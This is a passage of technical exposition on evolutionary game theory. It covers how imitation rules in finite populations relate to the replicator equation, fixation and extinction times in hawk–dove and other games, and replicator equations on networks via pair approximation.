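| 0.01 | 0.0 | 58 (impossible) | 5.8 |

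For a given β, the shift does not depend on population size, because it comes from the curvature of the rule. A larger population reduces only the noise, which allows a smaller β and so a smaller shift. With 10,000 players, the two errors are equal at about β = 0.3. With 100 players, no value of β makes both small. The 2005 rule is already linear, so weakening selection only adds noise.

Part of the confusion comes from the term "weak selection", which can mean either that w or β is small or that its product with N is small. Wu and colleagues use the second meaning, and their universal result for smooth copying rules holds when Nβ is far below 1. Noise dominates in that range, so the result can't justify using the replicator equation.

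Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, show that for the Moran process the order of the two limits can determine whether a single newcomer's strategy takes over with probability above 1/N, the probability if payoffs didn't matter. For a lone hawk among doves, their conditions put the probability slightly above 1/N if selection weakens first and the population grows afterwards, but not above 1/N if the population grows first. In the second case wN is large, and selection holds the hawks near one third of the population instead of letting them take over.

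### Same equation, different noise

Near the stable mix, the variance of the share is (T⁺ + T⁻)/(2N) divided by the rate at which selection removes a deviation. The table compares five rules at one third hawks, all with the same deterministic limit. The last column gives the population size at which the standard deviation falls to one percentage point.

| Rule | Steps with a switch | Standard deviation, 100 players | Players needed |
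|---|---|---|---|
| model player's success only | 30% | 9.4 hawks | 8,900 |
| 2005 rule with w = 1 | 22% | 7.1 hawks | 5,000 |
| own dissatisfaction only | 15% | 6.7 hawks | 4,400 |
| proportional imitation, realised payoffs | 13% | 5.4 hawks | 3,000 |
| proportional imitation, expected payoffs | almost none | at most 0.5 hawks | 50 or fewer |

The ranking depends on the rules' speeds as well as the number of switches. The success and dissatisfaction rules divide payoff gaps by 4, and the others here divide by 3. Under the 2005 rule, dividing by 4 instead of 3 weakens the pull towards the mix but leaves random copying just as frequent, so the standard deviation rises from 7.1 to 8.2 hawks. Under proportional imitation, the constant changes only the speed, because it scales all switches equally.

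Traulsen and colleagues (2012) identify the rules whose noise doesn't depend on the game. If a dove's probability of copying a hawk and that hawk's probability of copying the dove add up to the same constant whatever the payoffs, then T⁺ + T⁻ is that constant times x(1 − x). The 2005 rule and the Fermi rule meet this condition, but the Moran process and proportional imitation don't. With expected payoffs, proportional imitation produces no switches at all at the stable mix.

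### Populations that freeze

With proportional imitation and expected payoffs, a population can therefore stop changing at a mix of strategies, as a population of 99 does at 34 hawks. Galla calls this internal absorption. Simulations of 100 players in Galla's hawk–dove game all ended at 51 hawks, whatever mix they started from.

Only one kind of switch is possible on each side of the stopping point, so the average time to reach it is the sum of the average waiting times for each switch. Starting from 10 hawks among 99 players, it takes about 20 units of time, including 4.4 for the last switch. The time to reach the stopping point grows only with the logarithm of N, so a population a hundred times larger takes about 21 units longer.

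Freezing requires that the payoffs be equal at a whole number of hawks, so in the example N must be divisible by three. With three strategies, noise can still eliminate one before the population freezes. Galla simulated rock-paper-scissors games in which a win adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts. Some populations froze at equal shares, and others lost strategies until only one remained. For random starting points, the probability of being left with one strategy fell in proportion to 1/N.

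Internal absorption depends on players knowing expected payoffs exactly. If they compare the results of single games instead, switching continues at the stable mix and internal absorption disappears. If players tossed a coin whenever payoffs were equal, the population of 99 would step away from 34 hawks now and then, although selection would bring it straight back. The choice of payoff matters most for whether a strategy survives. In a simulation with expected payoffs and proportional imitation, a population that starts with both hawks and doves can never lose either, even with ten players, but with realised payoffs those ten players can lose their hawks within a few units of time.

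## Why does a finite population eventually depart from the equation?

Hawks and doves coexist forever under the replicator equation, but a finite population that follows the 2005 rule eventually loses one of them. The results differ because they take the limits of time and population size in opposite orders. The finite-time theorem fixes the length of time and lets N grow. If N is fixed and time grows instead, chance eventually carries the number of hawks to 0 or N. A larger N makes this less likely in any given period but doesn't prevent it.

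If population size and observation time both grow, the outcome depends on how fast the observation time grows relative to N. Under the 2005 rule with w = 1, the average time until hawks disappear grows roughly as exp(0.113N). After N² units of time, nearly every large population will still contain hawks, but after exp(0.2N) units, almost none will.

### How long does a population stay near a stable mix?

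Benaïm and Weibull proved that the stay lasts exponentially long in N for every attractor, meaning a state or set of states to which the equation returns after any small disturbance. Around the attractor there is a region U that a population starting inside it leaves before time t with probability at most

2m(t + 1) exp(−αN).

The average time until the population leaves U is at least exp(αN)/(4m) − 1, where m is one less than the number of strategies, as before. The constant α > 0 depends on the game, the copying rule and U, but not on N.

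The bound on the largest deviation becomes useless after ten or twenty units of time, so the proof restarts the comparison between the population and the equation after every unit. For hawks and doves, let U be all hawk shares between 10% and 60%. In one unit of time, the equation moves a share of 10% up to about 12% and a share of 60% down to about 54%. A population that stays within two percentage points of the solution for that unit is therefore still in U at the end of it. The next comparison starts from the population's current share, so errors from earlier units don't build up. The risk of a larger deviation is at most 2m exp(−αN) in each unit, and these risks add up over time.

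Benaïm and Weibull also show that during its stay a large population spends almost all its time close to the attractor. Such a state is metastable, meaning that the population stays there for a very long time but eventually leaves. By contrast, a population that starts a fixed distance from an unstable state leaves that state's surroundings after a time that stays bounded as N grows.

### When must one strategy take over?

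Two conditions together guarantee that a population ends with a single strategy:

- If some but not all players use a strategy, there is a positive probability that one of them abandons it.
- Nobody switches to a strategy that no one uses.

The first condition holds for the 2005 rule and the Fermi rule, but not for proportional imitation with expected payoffs, under which a mixed population can stop changing. The second condition holds for all pure imitation.

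In some cases, the population can end in only one of the two single-strategy states. Suppose players follow the proportional imitation rule and everybody plays one new game before each comparison. A lone hawk always meets a dove and earns 2, more than any dove, so it never switches. A lone dove earns 0 and may copy a hawk that has just met it and earned 2. Hawks therefore can't die out, and the population must end with hawks only, after a time that grows roughly as exp(0.86N). Hawks can die out under this rule only if players may act on old results or draw themselves as opponents.

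### Do hawks or doves win?

Let φ_i be the probability that hawks eventually take over a population that now has i of them, so that φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. After one step the number of hawks is i + 1, i − 1 or still i, and φ_i must equal the average of φ over these outcomes. This gives

T⁺(i)(φ_{i+1} − φ_i) = T⁻(i)(φ_i − φ_{i−1}).

Each increase in φ is therefore γ_i = T⁻(i)/T⁺(i) times the one before it. Adding the increases up and scaling them so that φ_N = 1 yields

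φ_i = (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1⋯γ_{i−1}) / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1⋯γ_{N−1}).

Traulsen and colleagues give the formula for i = 1, a single A-player. For hawks and doves under their rule with w = 1,

γ_i = (2N − 6 + 3i)/(4N − 3i).

With 100 players, γ is about 0.5 when there is one hawk, passes 1 just above 34 hawks and reaches 4.8 at 99 hawks. The last products in the denominator are very large, so φ is tiny for almost every starting number of hawks. Even a lone dove among 99 hawks takes over with probability 79%. The table shows what happens to populations that start at the stable mix.

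| Players | Average time until hawks are gone | Chance that hawks take over instead |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,300 units | 1 in 7 million |
| 100 | 440,000 units | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000 | 2.5 × 10⁴⁹ units | 1 in 10¹⁶⁰ |

If each player reconsiders their strategy once a day on average, hawks last about six years in a population of 50 and 1,200 years in a population of 100. In a population of 1,000, they last many times the age of the universe.

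The times follow from how rarely the population gets down to its last hawk. A population of 100 has exactly one hawk in about 7 of every million steps, and that hawk switches in 0.33% of those steps. Hawks therefore disappear about once in 44 million steps, or 440,000 units of time. This risk hardly changes while the population stays near the mix. With 50 players, for instance, about 4% of the populations that still have hawks lose them in any 100 units of time.

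The exponent comes from the products in the formula. For large N, the logarithm of γ_1⋯γ_i is roughly N times the integral of ln[(2 + 3s)/(4 − 3s)] from s = 0 to s = i/N. This integral is −0.113 at the mix of one third hawks and 0.372 at all hawks. The exponent for moving against selection from the mix is therefore 0.113N to reach all doves and 0.485N to reach all hawks. The time to lose the hawks is approximately 51 exp(0.113N)/√N, which is 4% too low for 100 players. Doves win because the mix is closer to all doves and because selection favors a lone dove among hawks more strongly than a lone hawk among doves.

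Weaker selection shortens the climb. For small w the exponent is about wN/9, which is only 1.1 for 100 players with w = 0.1.

### Can the same equation lead to different endings?

The replicator equation depends on the difference T⁺ − T⁻, but the takeover probabilities depend on the ratio T⁻/T⁺, so two rules can lead to the same equation and still differ in how long a mix survives. For example, the rule of imitating success gives the same equation as the 2005 rule, apart from a constant factor. But near the all-dove state, T⁻ is three quarters of T⁺ under the success rule and half of T⁺ under the 2005 rule. The exponent is 0.052 under the success rule and 0.113 under the 2005 rule, and among 100 players hawks last roughly 1,500 units of time instead of 440,000.

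Conversely, processes with different equations can have the same takeover probabilities, as the Moran process with fitness exp(βπ) and the Fermi rule do. Wu and colleagues prove that this pair is unique if copying depends only on the payoff difference and the copying probabilities in the two directions sum to 1. They consider games in which A always earns x and B always earns y. The ratio γ is then the same in every state, so two processes have the same φ only if they have the same γ. The ratio of the two fitnesses must therefore depend only on x − y, and only an exponential function has this property.

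Thus no imitation rule based on payoff differences gives the same takeover probabilities as the Moran process with fitness f = 1 − w + wπ. A rule that uses both payoffs separately does, if the focal individual copies the model with probability f_model/(f_model + f_focal). The time to takeover will generally change, however.

### How does the ending depend on the game?

In *Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations*, Fudenberg and Imhof (2008) worked out how N affects the chance that a single newcomer's strategy takes over, both under the 2005 rule and in the Moran process. The table compares the outcomes under the 2005 rule with the equation's predictions.

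| Type of game | Replicator equation | Finite population | Time until one strategy is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| one strategy always better | better strategy takes over | same, unless it starts with very few players | grows as ln N |
| two stable pure states | starting point decides | same, except near the threshold | grows as ln N |
| stable mix | both strategies coexist forever | near the mix, then one strategy | grows exponentially in N |
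| closed orbits between two populations | endless cycles | cycles widen until a strategy dies out | grows as N |

If one strategy is always better, a single newcomer who uses it takes over with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero as N grows, while the probability for a worse strategy falls exponentially. Under the equation, defectors win from any nonzero starting share, but in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with 200 players and w = 0.9, a lone defector takes over only 46% of the time and otherwise disappears. With 20 defectors at the start, the chance that they all disappear is about 4 in a million.

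When all-A and all-B are both stable, the chance that a single player of one type takes over a population of the other falls exponentially with the population size N. In Loginov's game, selection favors A only when A-players make up more than 30% of the population. A single A-player among B-players takes over with a probability proportional to exp(−0.133N)/√N. For a single B-player among A-players, the exponent is −0.970N. This probability falls faster because A's share must drop from 100% to 30% before selection helps B.

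In games with a stable mix, at least one of the two strategies can spread from a single newcomer to the whole population with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero as the population grows. In the example, that strategy is dove, and its probability approaches 80%.

### Are all stable mixes metastable?

In *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, revised in July 2026, Chalub and Souza ask when a stable mix of the replicator equation can be detected in the takeover probabilities of the Moran process. They let selection weaken with population size N as N^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, so that the replicator equation is the correct limit.

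They describe the game by a potential V(x), which is minus the area under the payoff gap between 0 and x. For hawks and doves, V is 0 at no hawks, −1/6 at one third hawks and 1/2 at all hawks. The graph of V is a valley with two rims of different height. For large N, the probability that hawks take over from a share x is approximately

φ(x) = ∫₀ˣ exp(wN V(s)) ds / ∫₀¹ exp(wN V(s)) ds.

The higher rim dominates the denominator, so as wN grows, φ goes to zero from every mixed start, and the population leaves the valley over the lower rim and ends up all doves. Judged only by its final outcome, this coexistence game looks like one in which dove is always better.

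The paper calls the two models compatible if the takeover probabilities reflect every stable state of the equation. A stable mix then has to show up as a plateau, a range of starting points with the same probability strictly between 0 and 1. For games between two players, the results are:

- Games with one better strategy are compatible.
- Games with two stable pure states are compatible.
- Games with a stable mix are compatible only if the mix is exactly one half, since only then do the two rims have the same height.

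Other mixes can be compatible if more than two players interact at once. Three players are enough for a mix strictly between one third and two thirds, and the number needed grows without limit as the mix approaches 0 or 1. Even then, the rims must be exactly equal, so an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs destroys the plateau.

The paper calls mixes that pass this test "essentially metastable". The test concerns only which strategy wins, and the paper does not set out to study how the process evolves over time. A mix that fails the test can still last exponentially long, as one third hawks does. The paper suggests that exponentially long stays may be limited to mixes that pass, and it calculates that in a population of 100, one strategy takes longer to win when the mix is close to one half. But for a fixed copying rule, Benaïm and Weibull's bound applies to every stable mix, whether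 or not the rims are equal.

Chalub and Souza propose that selection may help to explain Lewontin's paradox, the observation that large populations contain much less genetic diversity than neutral theory predicts. They expect lasting mixes to be rare except perhaps in populations of intermediate size. But if hawks take 10⁴⁹ units of time to die out, their eventual extinction can't explain why a real population lacks them.

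The paper also warns against computing φ directly for large N. In a game that treats both strategies alike, the probability from an even split must be one half, but the paper's Python and Julia programs returned values that approached zero because rounding errors accumulated. The integral formula gave the right answer.

### What happens to endless cycles?

Richard Dawkins's Battle of the Sexes is a game between males and females with the same structure as matching pennies. Females are either coy, insisting on a long courtship, or fast. Males are either faithful or philanderers. Coy females do better when most males philander. Once most females are coy, faithful males do better. As faithful males become common, fast females do better, and this favours philanderers again. Each player earns 1 or −1, and the orbits are again closed.

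In this game, Traulsen and colleagues found outward spirals at every finite population size under their own rule, but only below a critical size under the Moran process. They measured the distance from the even mix by H = −x(1 − x)y(1 − y), where x is the share of faithful males and y the share of coy females. An outward spiral, in which H rises, ends when one sex loses a strategy. If only coy females remain, faithful males have a permanent advantage and almost certainly take over, unless few of them are left.

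Claussen derived both results analytically in *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts*. Averaged over all states with equal weight, H rises by 1/(18N²) per step under the 2005 rule, regardless of selection strength. The same holds for the Fermi rule and any other smooth rule based on payoff differences. Selection pushes H up in some states and down in others, and the contributions of males and females cancel exactly, leaving only the effect of noise.

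Under the Moran process, the contributions don't cancel. One sex's average payoff is always minus the other's, so dividing by average fitness speeds up one sex while it slows the other. For weak selection, the average change in H per step is

1/(18N²) − 2w²/(900N).

The two terms balance at a critical size of N = 25/w², which is about 280 players of each sex for w = 0.3 and 2,500 for w = 0.1. In Claussen's simulations with 10,000 players and w = 0.5, the Moran process moved to the even mix and stayed close to it, whereas H wandered at random under the 2005 rule. The Moran population also eventually loses a strategy, but only after a long metastable period. The calculation averages over all states, so it doesn't describe behavior on any particular orbit, and the critical size is only approximate.

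### Can a harsher penalty end crime?

In the inspection game, the mix at which nobody gains by switching has a crime share of k/r, where k is the cost of an inspection and r the reward for catching a criminal. This share doesn't depend on the penalty p or the gain from crime g, which is the paradox in the title of *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. The paradox remains under the replicator equation, because the average crime share over a cycle is also k/r.

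In a finite population the cycles end, and the penalty influences which strategies remain. The paper's simulations had 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors and ran until each group had a single strategy left, with 100,000 runs for each setting. At the start, half the citizens were criminals and half the inspectors inspected. For a fixed gain from crime, crime almost always died out if the penalty was either very large or barely larger than the gain. It was most likely to take over at penalties in between.

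This pattern follows from the shape of the orbits. With a very large penalty, the orbit passes close to zero crime, where noise can easily remove the last criminals. With a light penalty, it passes close to the state in which every inspector inspects. If noise removes the last inspector who doesn't inspect, crime is no longer worthwhile and citizens abandon it, though this takes a very long time.

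The paper attributes the effect of large penalties to Δ, which grows with the penalty and so slows the inspectors. But Δ divides all copying probabilities, so by itself it slows citizens just as much and should hardly affect who wins. A larger penalty does, however, change the size of the citizens' payoff gaps relative to the inspectors'.

If there are very few inspectors, p and g no longer matter, and the outcome depends on the initial crime share. If that share is below k/r, inspecting has a lower payoff than not inspecting, so all inspectors soon stop and all citizens end up committing crime. If it is above k/r, all inspectors soon inspect and crime disappears. This result relies on the assumption that each inspector revises far more often than each citizen, so it wouldn't be safe to base a penalty policy on it.

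### What does rare experimentation change?

People sometimes try a strategy that nobody around them uses. Because of this experimentation, which biologists call mutation, no strategy disappears for good. The population then has a long-run distribution, the fraction of time it spends in each state.

Fudenberg and Imhof study the case in which experiments are so rare that each newcomer's strategy either takes over or vanishes before the next experiment. The population then spends nearly all its time in pure states and moves between them at rates proportional to the newcomers' takeover probabilities. For 100 hawks and doves under the 2005 rule with w = 1, the population spends a fraction of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the time in the all-hawk state, the rest in the all-dove state, and none at the mix of one third hawks.

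The order of limits matters here too. Suppose a dove who revises tries hawk with probability ε. In an all-dove population of 100, about half of these new hawks spread until the population reaches the stable mix. With ε = 10⁻⁶, such a spread begins about every 20,000 units of time, and the mix then lasts 440,000 units, so the population spends about 96% of its time there. With ε = 10⁻⁹, it spends about 2%. For 1,000 players, ε would have to be below about 10⁻⁵² for the population to spend most of its time in the pure states. The rare-experimentation method is therefore unsuitable for large populations with a stable mix, and Fudenberg and Imhof note that reversing the order of the limits can change the result for hawk–dove games.

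Benaïm and Weibull take the limits in the other order, holding the rate of experimentation fixed while N grows. If one attractor is harder to leave than to reach from anywhere else, the population spends nearly all its time close to it. A population of hawks and doves then stays close to one third hawks. In Loginov's game, both orders favour A, because the switch from B to A has a smaller exponent (0.133) than the reverse switch (0.970). Under the replicator equation, the starting point determines which strategy takes over.

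The effect of population size also depends on the game's other parameters. Fudenberg and Imhof consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma with four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move) and win-stay, lose-shift (cooperate first, then repeat the last move after a good result and switch after a bad one). For any finite number of rounds, a large enough population nearly always defects. With infinitely many rounds, it spends about two thirds of its time on tit-for-tat and one third on win-stay, lose-shift, provided the latter can resist defectors. If the number of rounds is large but finite, populations of intermediate size behave as in the infinite game, so the limit N → ∞ gives the wrong strategy for them.

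## What changes when players meet only their neighbours?

The derivation assumes a well-mixed population in two places. First, the focal player is a dove and the model player a hawk with probability x(1 − x), because the model player can be anyone. Second, both players have met the same mix of opponents, so x alone determines their expected payoffs. Neither assumption holds on a network, where people play with and copy only their neighbours. Copying makes neighbours more likely to share a strategy, so hawks have more hawk neighbours than doves do.

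### Hawks and doves on a ring

Suppose 99 players stand in a ring. Each plays both neighbours, averages the two payoffs and follows the proportional imitation rule, with one of the two neighbours as the model player. One third of the players are hawks, which is the rest point of the replicator equation. The outcome depends on where the hawks stand.

| | One block of 33 hawks | Hawk, dove, dove, hawk, dove, dove, … |
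|---|---|---|
| A hawk next to a dove earns | 0 | 2 |
| A dove next to a hawk earns | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a focal dove observes a hawk (well-mixed: 22%) | 1% | 33% |
| Expected change in the number of hawks per unit of time | −0.17 | +16.5 |

The block loses one hawk every six units of time on average, until two are left. One of these then copies a dove, leaving a single hawk. That hawk has a dove on each side and earns 2, so a neighbour copies it, and the block alternates between one and two hawks forever. A longer ring with a single block ends the same way, so its final hawk share is close to zero instead of one third.

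The number of hawks is no longer a Markov chain, because T⁺ and T⁻ depend on the whole arrangement of hawks and doves. With 99 players, there are 2⁹⁹ possible arrangements.

Blocks of players with the same strategy form even when payoffs play no role. Suppose that each focal player copies a random neighbour. Each player's strategy can then be traced back in time from neighbour to neighbour, along a random walk, and two players whose walks have met use the same strategy. *Evolutionary Games on the Torus with Weak Selection* (2015) explains that two walks on an infinite line or square grid are sure to meet, so uniform regions keep growing. In three or more dimensions the walks may never meet, and different strategies persist side by side. Clustering can then settle at an intermediate level, and the population can be described much more simply.

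### Counting pairs of neighbours

Pair approximation describes the population by the hawk share x and by how often neighbours use the same strategy. Suppose that everybody has k neighbours. Let q(A|A) be the chance that a random neighbour of a hawk is a hawk, and q(A|B) the chance that a random neighbour of a dove is a hawk. The method assumes that these numbers are enough to describe a neighbourhood, so that knowing one neighbour of a dove is a hawk gives no information about the dove's other neighbours. This is plausible on a tree, where a player's neighbours are connected only through that player, and nearly as plausible on a large random network, where short loops are rare.

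When selection is weak, clustering changes much faster than the hawk share x. Under the Fermi rule with a small β, about half of all comparisons lead to copying, whatever the payoffs. Clusters therefore form at a speed that hardly depends on β, while payoffs change the hawk share at a speed proportional to β, so one can hold x constant and find the level at which clustering settles.

To find out, count the links that join a hawk and a dove. When a dove copies a neighbouring hawk, the link between them stops being mixed. Its other k − 1 links change too: those to hawks stop being mixed and those to doves become mixed. The expected change in the number of mixed links is

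−1 + (k − 1)(1 − 2q(A|B)).

A hawk that copies a dove changes the number by −1 + (k − 1)(1 − 2q(B|A)). Both switches are equally frequent when payoffs hardly matter, so clustering settles when the two expressions add up to zero. Counting the mixed links from either end also gives x q(B|A) = (1 − x) q(A|B). Together, the two conditions yield

q(A|A) = [(k − 2)x + 1]/(k − 1) and q(A|B) = (k − 2)x/(k − 1).

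With four neighbours and one third hawks, 56% of a hawk's neighbours are hawks, compared with 22% of a dove's. If players start in random places, this difference reaches 90% of its final size within about four units of time. With β = 0.01, the hawk share changes by less than one percentage point in that time. With two neighbours (k = 2), the formula gives q(A|A) = 1, which means that players with the same strategy form complete blocks, as on the ring.

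### The replicator equation on graphs

Now let a hawk and a dove who are neighbours compare the sums of their payoffs from all k games. The hawk has played this dove and k − 1 others, so it expects

b + (k − 1)[a q(A|A) + b q(B|A)] = a + b + (k − 2)π_A.

The dove expects c + d + (k − 2)π_B in the same way. In other words, each has played the other, each has one extra neighbour of its own kind, and the remaining k − 2 neighbours are an ordinary sample of the population. For small β, the two copying probabilities differ by β/2 times the payoff gap. Multiplying this by the chance of drawing a mixed pair, x(1 − x)(k − 2)/(k − 1), gives

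dx/dt = β(k − 2)²/(2(k − 1)) × x(1 − x)[π_A − π_B + (a + b − c − d)/(k − 2)].

This is the replicator equation again, with a different constant and a correction to the payoff gap. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, derived it for any number of strategies. One only has to replace each payoff a_ij by a_ij + b_ij, where

b_ij = (a_ii + a_ij − a_ji − a_jj)/(k − 2).

Their main text covers three other update rules, and the appendix covers pairwise comparison. Pairwise comparison has the same correction as birth-death updating, in which a player chosen in proportion to fitness replaces a random neighbour.

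In the hawk–dove game, a + b − c − d = −1, which is the sum of b − c = 2 and a − d = −3. The first term favours hawks and arises because the compared players have played each other, as in Hauert and Miękisz's model. The second comes from clustering and favours doves. With k = 4 the correction is −1/2, so the bracket becomes 1/2 − 3x and the stable share of hawks falls from one third to one sixth. But just after players are placed at random, hawks at a share of one third gain, because clusters have not formed yet.

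The size of the correction depends on the update rule. In death-birth updating, a random player dies and the neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to fitness. In what Ohtsuki and Nowak call imitation updating, a player keeps its strategy or copies any one of its neighbours, again in proportion to fitness. (This is not pairwise imitation, which involves only one neighbour.) Their formulas give the following stable hawk shares:

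| Neighbours | Pairwise comparison | Imitation updating | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 28% | 20% | 18% |
| 20 | 31% | 28% | 28% |
| everybody | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The review by Roca and colleagues gives the corrections with the labels for imitation and death-birth updating swapped.

The best-known result about games on networks also depends on the update rule. Suppose cooperators pay a cost to give each neighbour a benefit. Under death-birth updating, cooperation spreads if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours. This condition doesn't apply to models of pairwise imitation, because under pairwise comparison cooperators lose at every ratio. The fewer neighbours they have, the faster they lose relative to the well-mixed equation.

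### How far to trust pair approximation

Pair approximation leaves out triangles, in which two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (2018) calls the equation a very good approximation for very large regular networks with negligible clustering. The approximation also requires weak selection. In death-birth simulations in *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, with 500 players and three neighbours each, the average change in the share of cooperators matched the prediction at a selection strength of 0.01, apart from small systematic deviations, but not at 0.1.

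Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, review an exact alternative called coalescent theory, which uses the ancestries described above. For weak selection, it can determine whether a single cooperator takes over any given network with a probability above 1/N. It accounts for triangles, but it gives only final outcomes, not the path of the shares. It also takes a lot of computation, because it involves an N² × N² matrix. The largest population that Wang and colleagues found in the literature has about 5,000 players.

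*Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026) adds noise to the graph equation for birth-death updating with three strategies. It examines whether a population that uses one strategy can resist ten newcomers split between the other two. In its hawk–dove–bourgeois game, a bourgeois population can no longer resist the newcomers when the number of neighbours falls below a critical value. The effect depends on the payoffs. In the earlier example with these three strategies, the correction raises the payoff of bourgeois by 2/(k − 2) against hawks and 1/(k − 2) against doves, so having fewer neighbours helps bourgeois under the graph equation. The paper's takeover formula is an expansion in which the effect of selection grows with wN, so it applies only where noise dominates.

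### A proof for death-birth updating

Chen (2021), in *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games*, proves convergence without pair approximation. The theorem concerns death-birth updating on a sequence of ever larger networks and assumes the following:

- No player is far more connected than the rest. More exactly, a random walk on the network spends a share of its time at each player that stays within fixed multiples of 1/N.
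- The random walk forgets its starting point quickly compared with the time scale on which the shares change.
- Selection weakens as the population grows, but on typical networks wN goes to infinity.
- The starting shares converge, as do three constants that describe how often the ancestries of nearby players meet.

If time is measured in units proportional to 1/w, the whole path of the shares converges in distribution to the solution of a replicator equation with modified payoffs. The condition on w is the same as for the Moran process in a well-mixed population. Chen also shows that the remaining fluctuations, suitably scaled up, become Gaussian.

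The networks in Chen's theorem need not be regular or resemble trees. This partly confirms a conjecture by Ohtsuki and Nowak, who expected their equation to hold on many irregular networks. They expected the average number of neighbours to replace k, but Chen's constants depend on the network in a way that is usually hard to calculate. Even on random regular networks, the theorem recovers their explicit corrections only for cooperators who pay a cost to benefit others, not for general payoffs. In that case, the benefit is multiplied by the probability that a random walk is back at its starting point after two steps. On a large random network where each player has k neighbours, this probability is 1/k, so the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed k for cooperation to spread.

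The theorem doesn't cover the square grid, where random walks mix so slowly that the permitted selection strengths are too weak for payoffs to appear in the limit. Without mutation, the limiting shares there stay constant. The theorem also doesn't justify the correction for pairwise comparison, because it covers only death-birth updating.

### Simulations with strong selection

When payoffs strongly affect copying, the hawk share changes as fast as the clusters, so the separation of speeds no longer holds. Roca and colleagues therefore rely on simulations of 10,000 players over 10,000 time units, with 100 runs for each setting. They use proportional imitation so that any difference from the replicator equation comes from the network rather than the copying rule.

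On regular networks, the effect of meeting only neighbours depends mainly on the type of game. It is negligible where cooperating is the better choice against any opponent, and small in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation spreads more easily in stag hunts, where each strategy is the best reply to itself, and less easily in snowdrift games, where each is the best reply to the other. Random networks and square grids give similar results when each player has four neighbours. With six or eight neighbours, the effect fades on random networks but remains on grids, which Roca and colleagues attribute to triangles of mutual neighbours.

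Their explanation is that triangles preserve local groups with many cooperators. In a stag hunt, defectors at the edge of a group above the threshold switch to cooperating. In a snowdrift game, a group with more cooperators than the stable mix loses members, because defectors next to it earn more.

The running example shows how far imitation on a network can depart from the weak-selection equation. Adding 2 to every payoff and dividing by 3 changes only the speed of proportional imitation on a regular network, and turns the example into a snowdrift game in which a hawk earns 4/3 against a dove. Roca and colleagues examine a family of games that includes this one on a grid with eight neighbours, and find that cooperation falls below its well-mixed level once the defector's payoff against a cooperator exceeds about 1.15. Since 4/3 is above that threshold, the grid should have more hawks than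 the well-mixed one third, while the graph equation for k = 8 gives 28%. Strong selection and triangles in the grid both violate that equation's assumptions, and here they reverse the direction of its correction.

If players on the same grid instead always copy their most successful neighbour, the crossover moves from 1.15 to about 1.7. Martin Nowak and Robert May used this rule in 1992 when they found that cooperators can survive in a spatial prisoner's dilemma. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004, using proportional imitation, that space often hinders cooperation in snowdrift games. Roca and colleagues found that the two results differ mostly because of the copying rule.

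Networks in which a few players have very many neighbours favour cooperation in snowdrift games. A well-connected player earns a high total payoff, so its neighbours copy it. If it defects, its neighbours soon defect too and its payoff falls sharply, but a well-connected cooperator earns even more once its neighbours cooperate.

Roca and colleagues used the Fermi rule on a grid where each player has eight neighbours. When they lowered the selection strength β from 10 to 0.01, the network's effect shrank and became more similar between stag hunts and snowdrift games. Results for weak selection are therefore a poor guide to strong selection on networks, even in games where weak and strong selection give similar results in a well-mixed population.

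### Games in groups

*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* derives replicator equations for games with more than two players under weak selection. A strategy's share grows in proportion to the expected payoff of its users minus the expected payoff of their neighbours. The neighbours' expected payoff replaces the population's average payoff because players compare themselves only with neighbours.

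Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, track the composition of whole groups instead of pairs, again assuming weak selection and death-birth updating. Suppose three people play a public goods game, in which each contribution produces a benefit that all three share equally. In a well-mixed population, contributing is advantageous only if the benefit is more than three times the cost. If everybody belongs to four such groups on a large network, their formula lowers this threshold to 2.4. Pairwise games can reproduce such results as long as benefits simply add up. The group method is necessary when each further contribution is worth more or less than the one before.

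Simulations of group games have also produced sudden jumps to cooperation that require a critical mass of cooperators. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) cautions that such jumps don't prove that groups are essential, because many models with reinforcing effects produce them.
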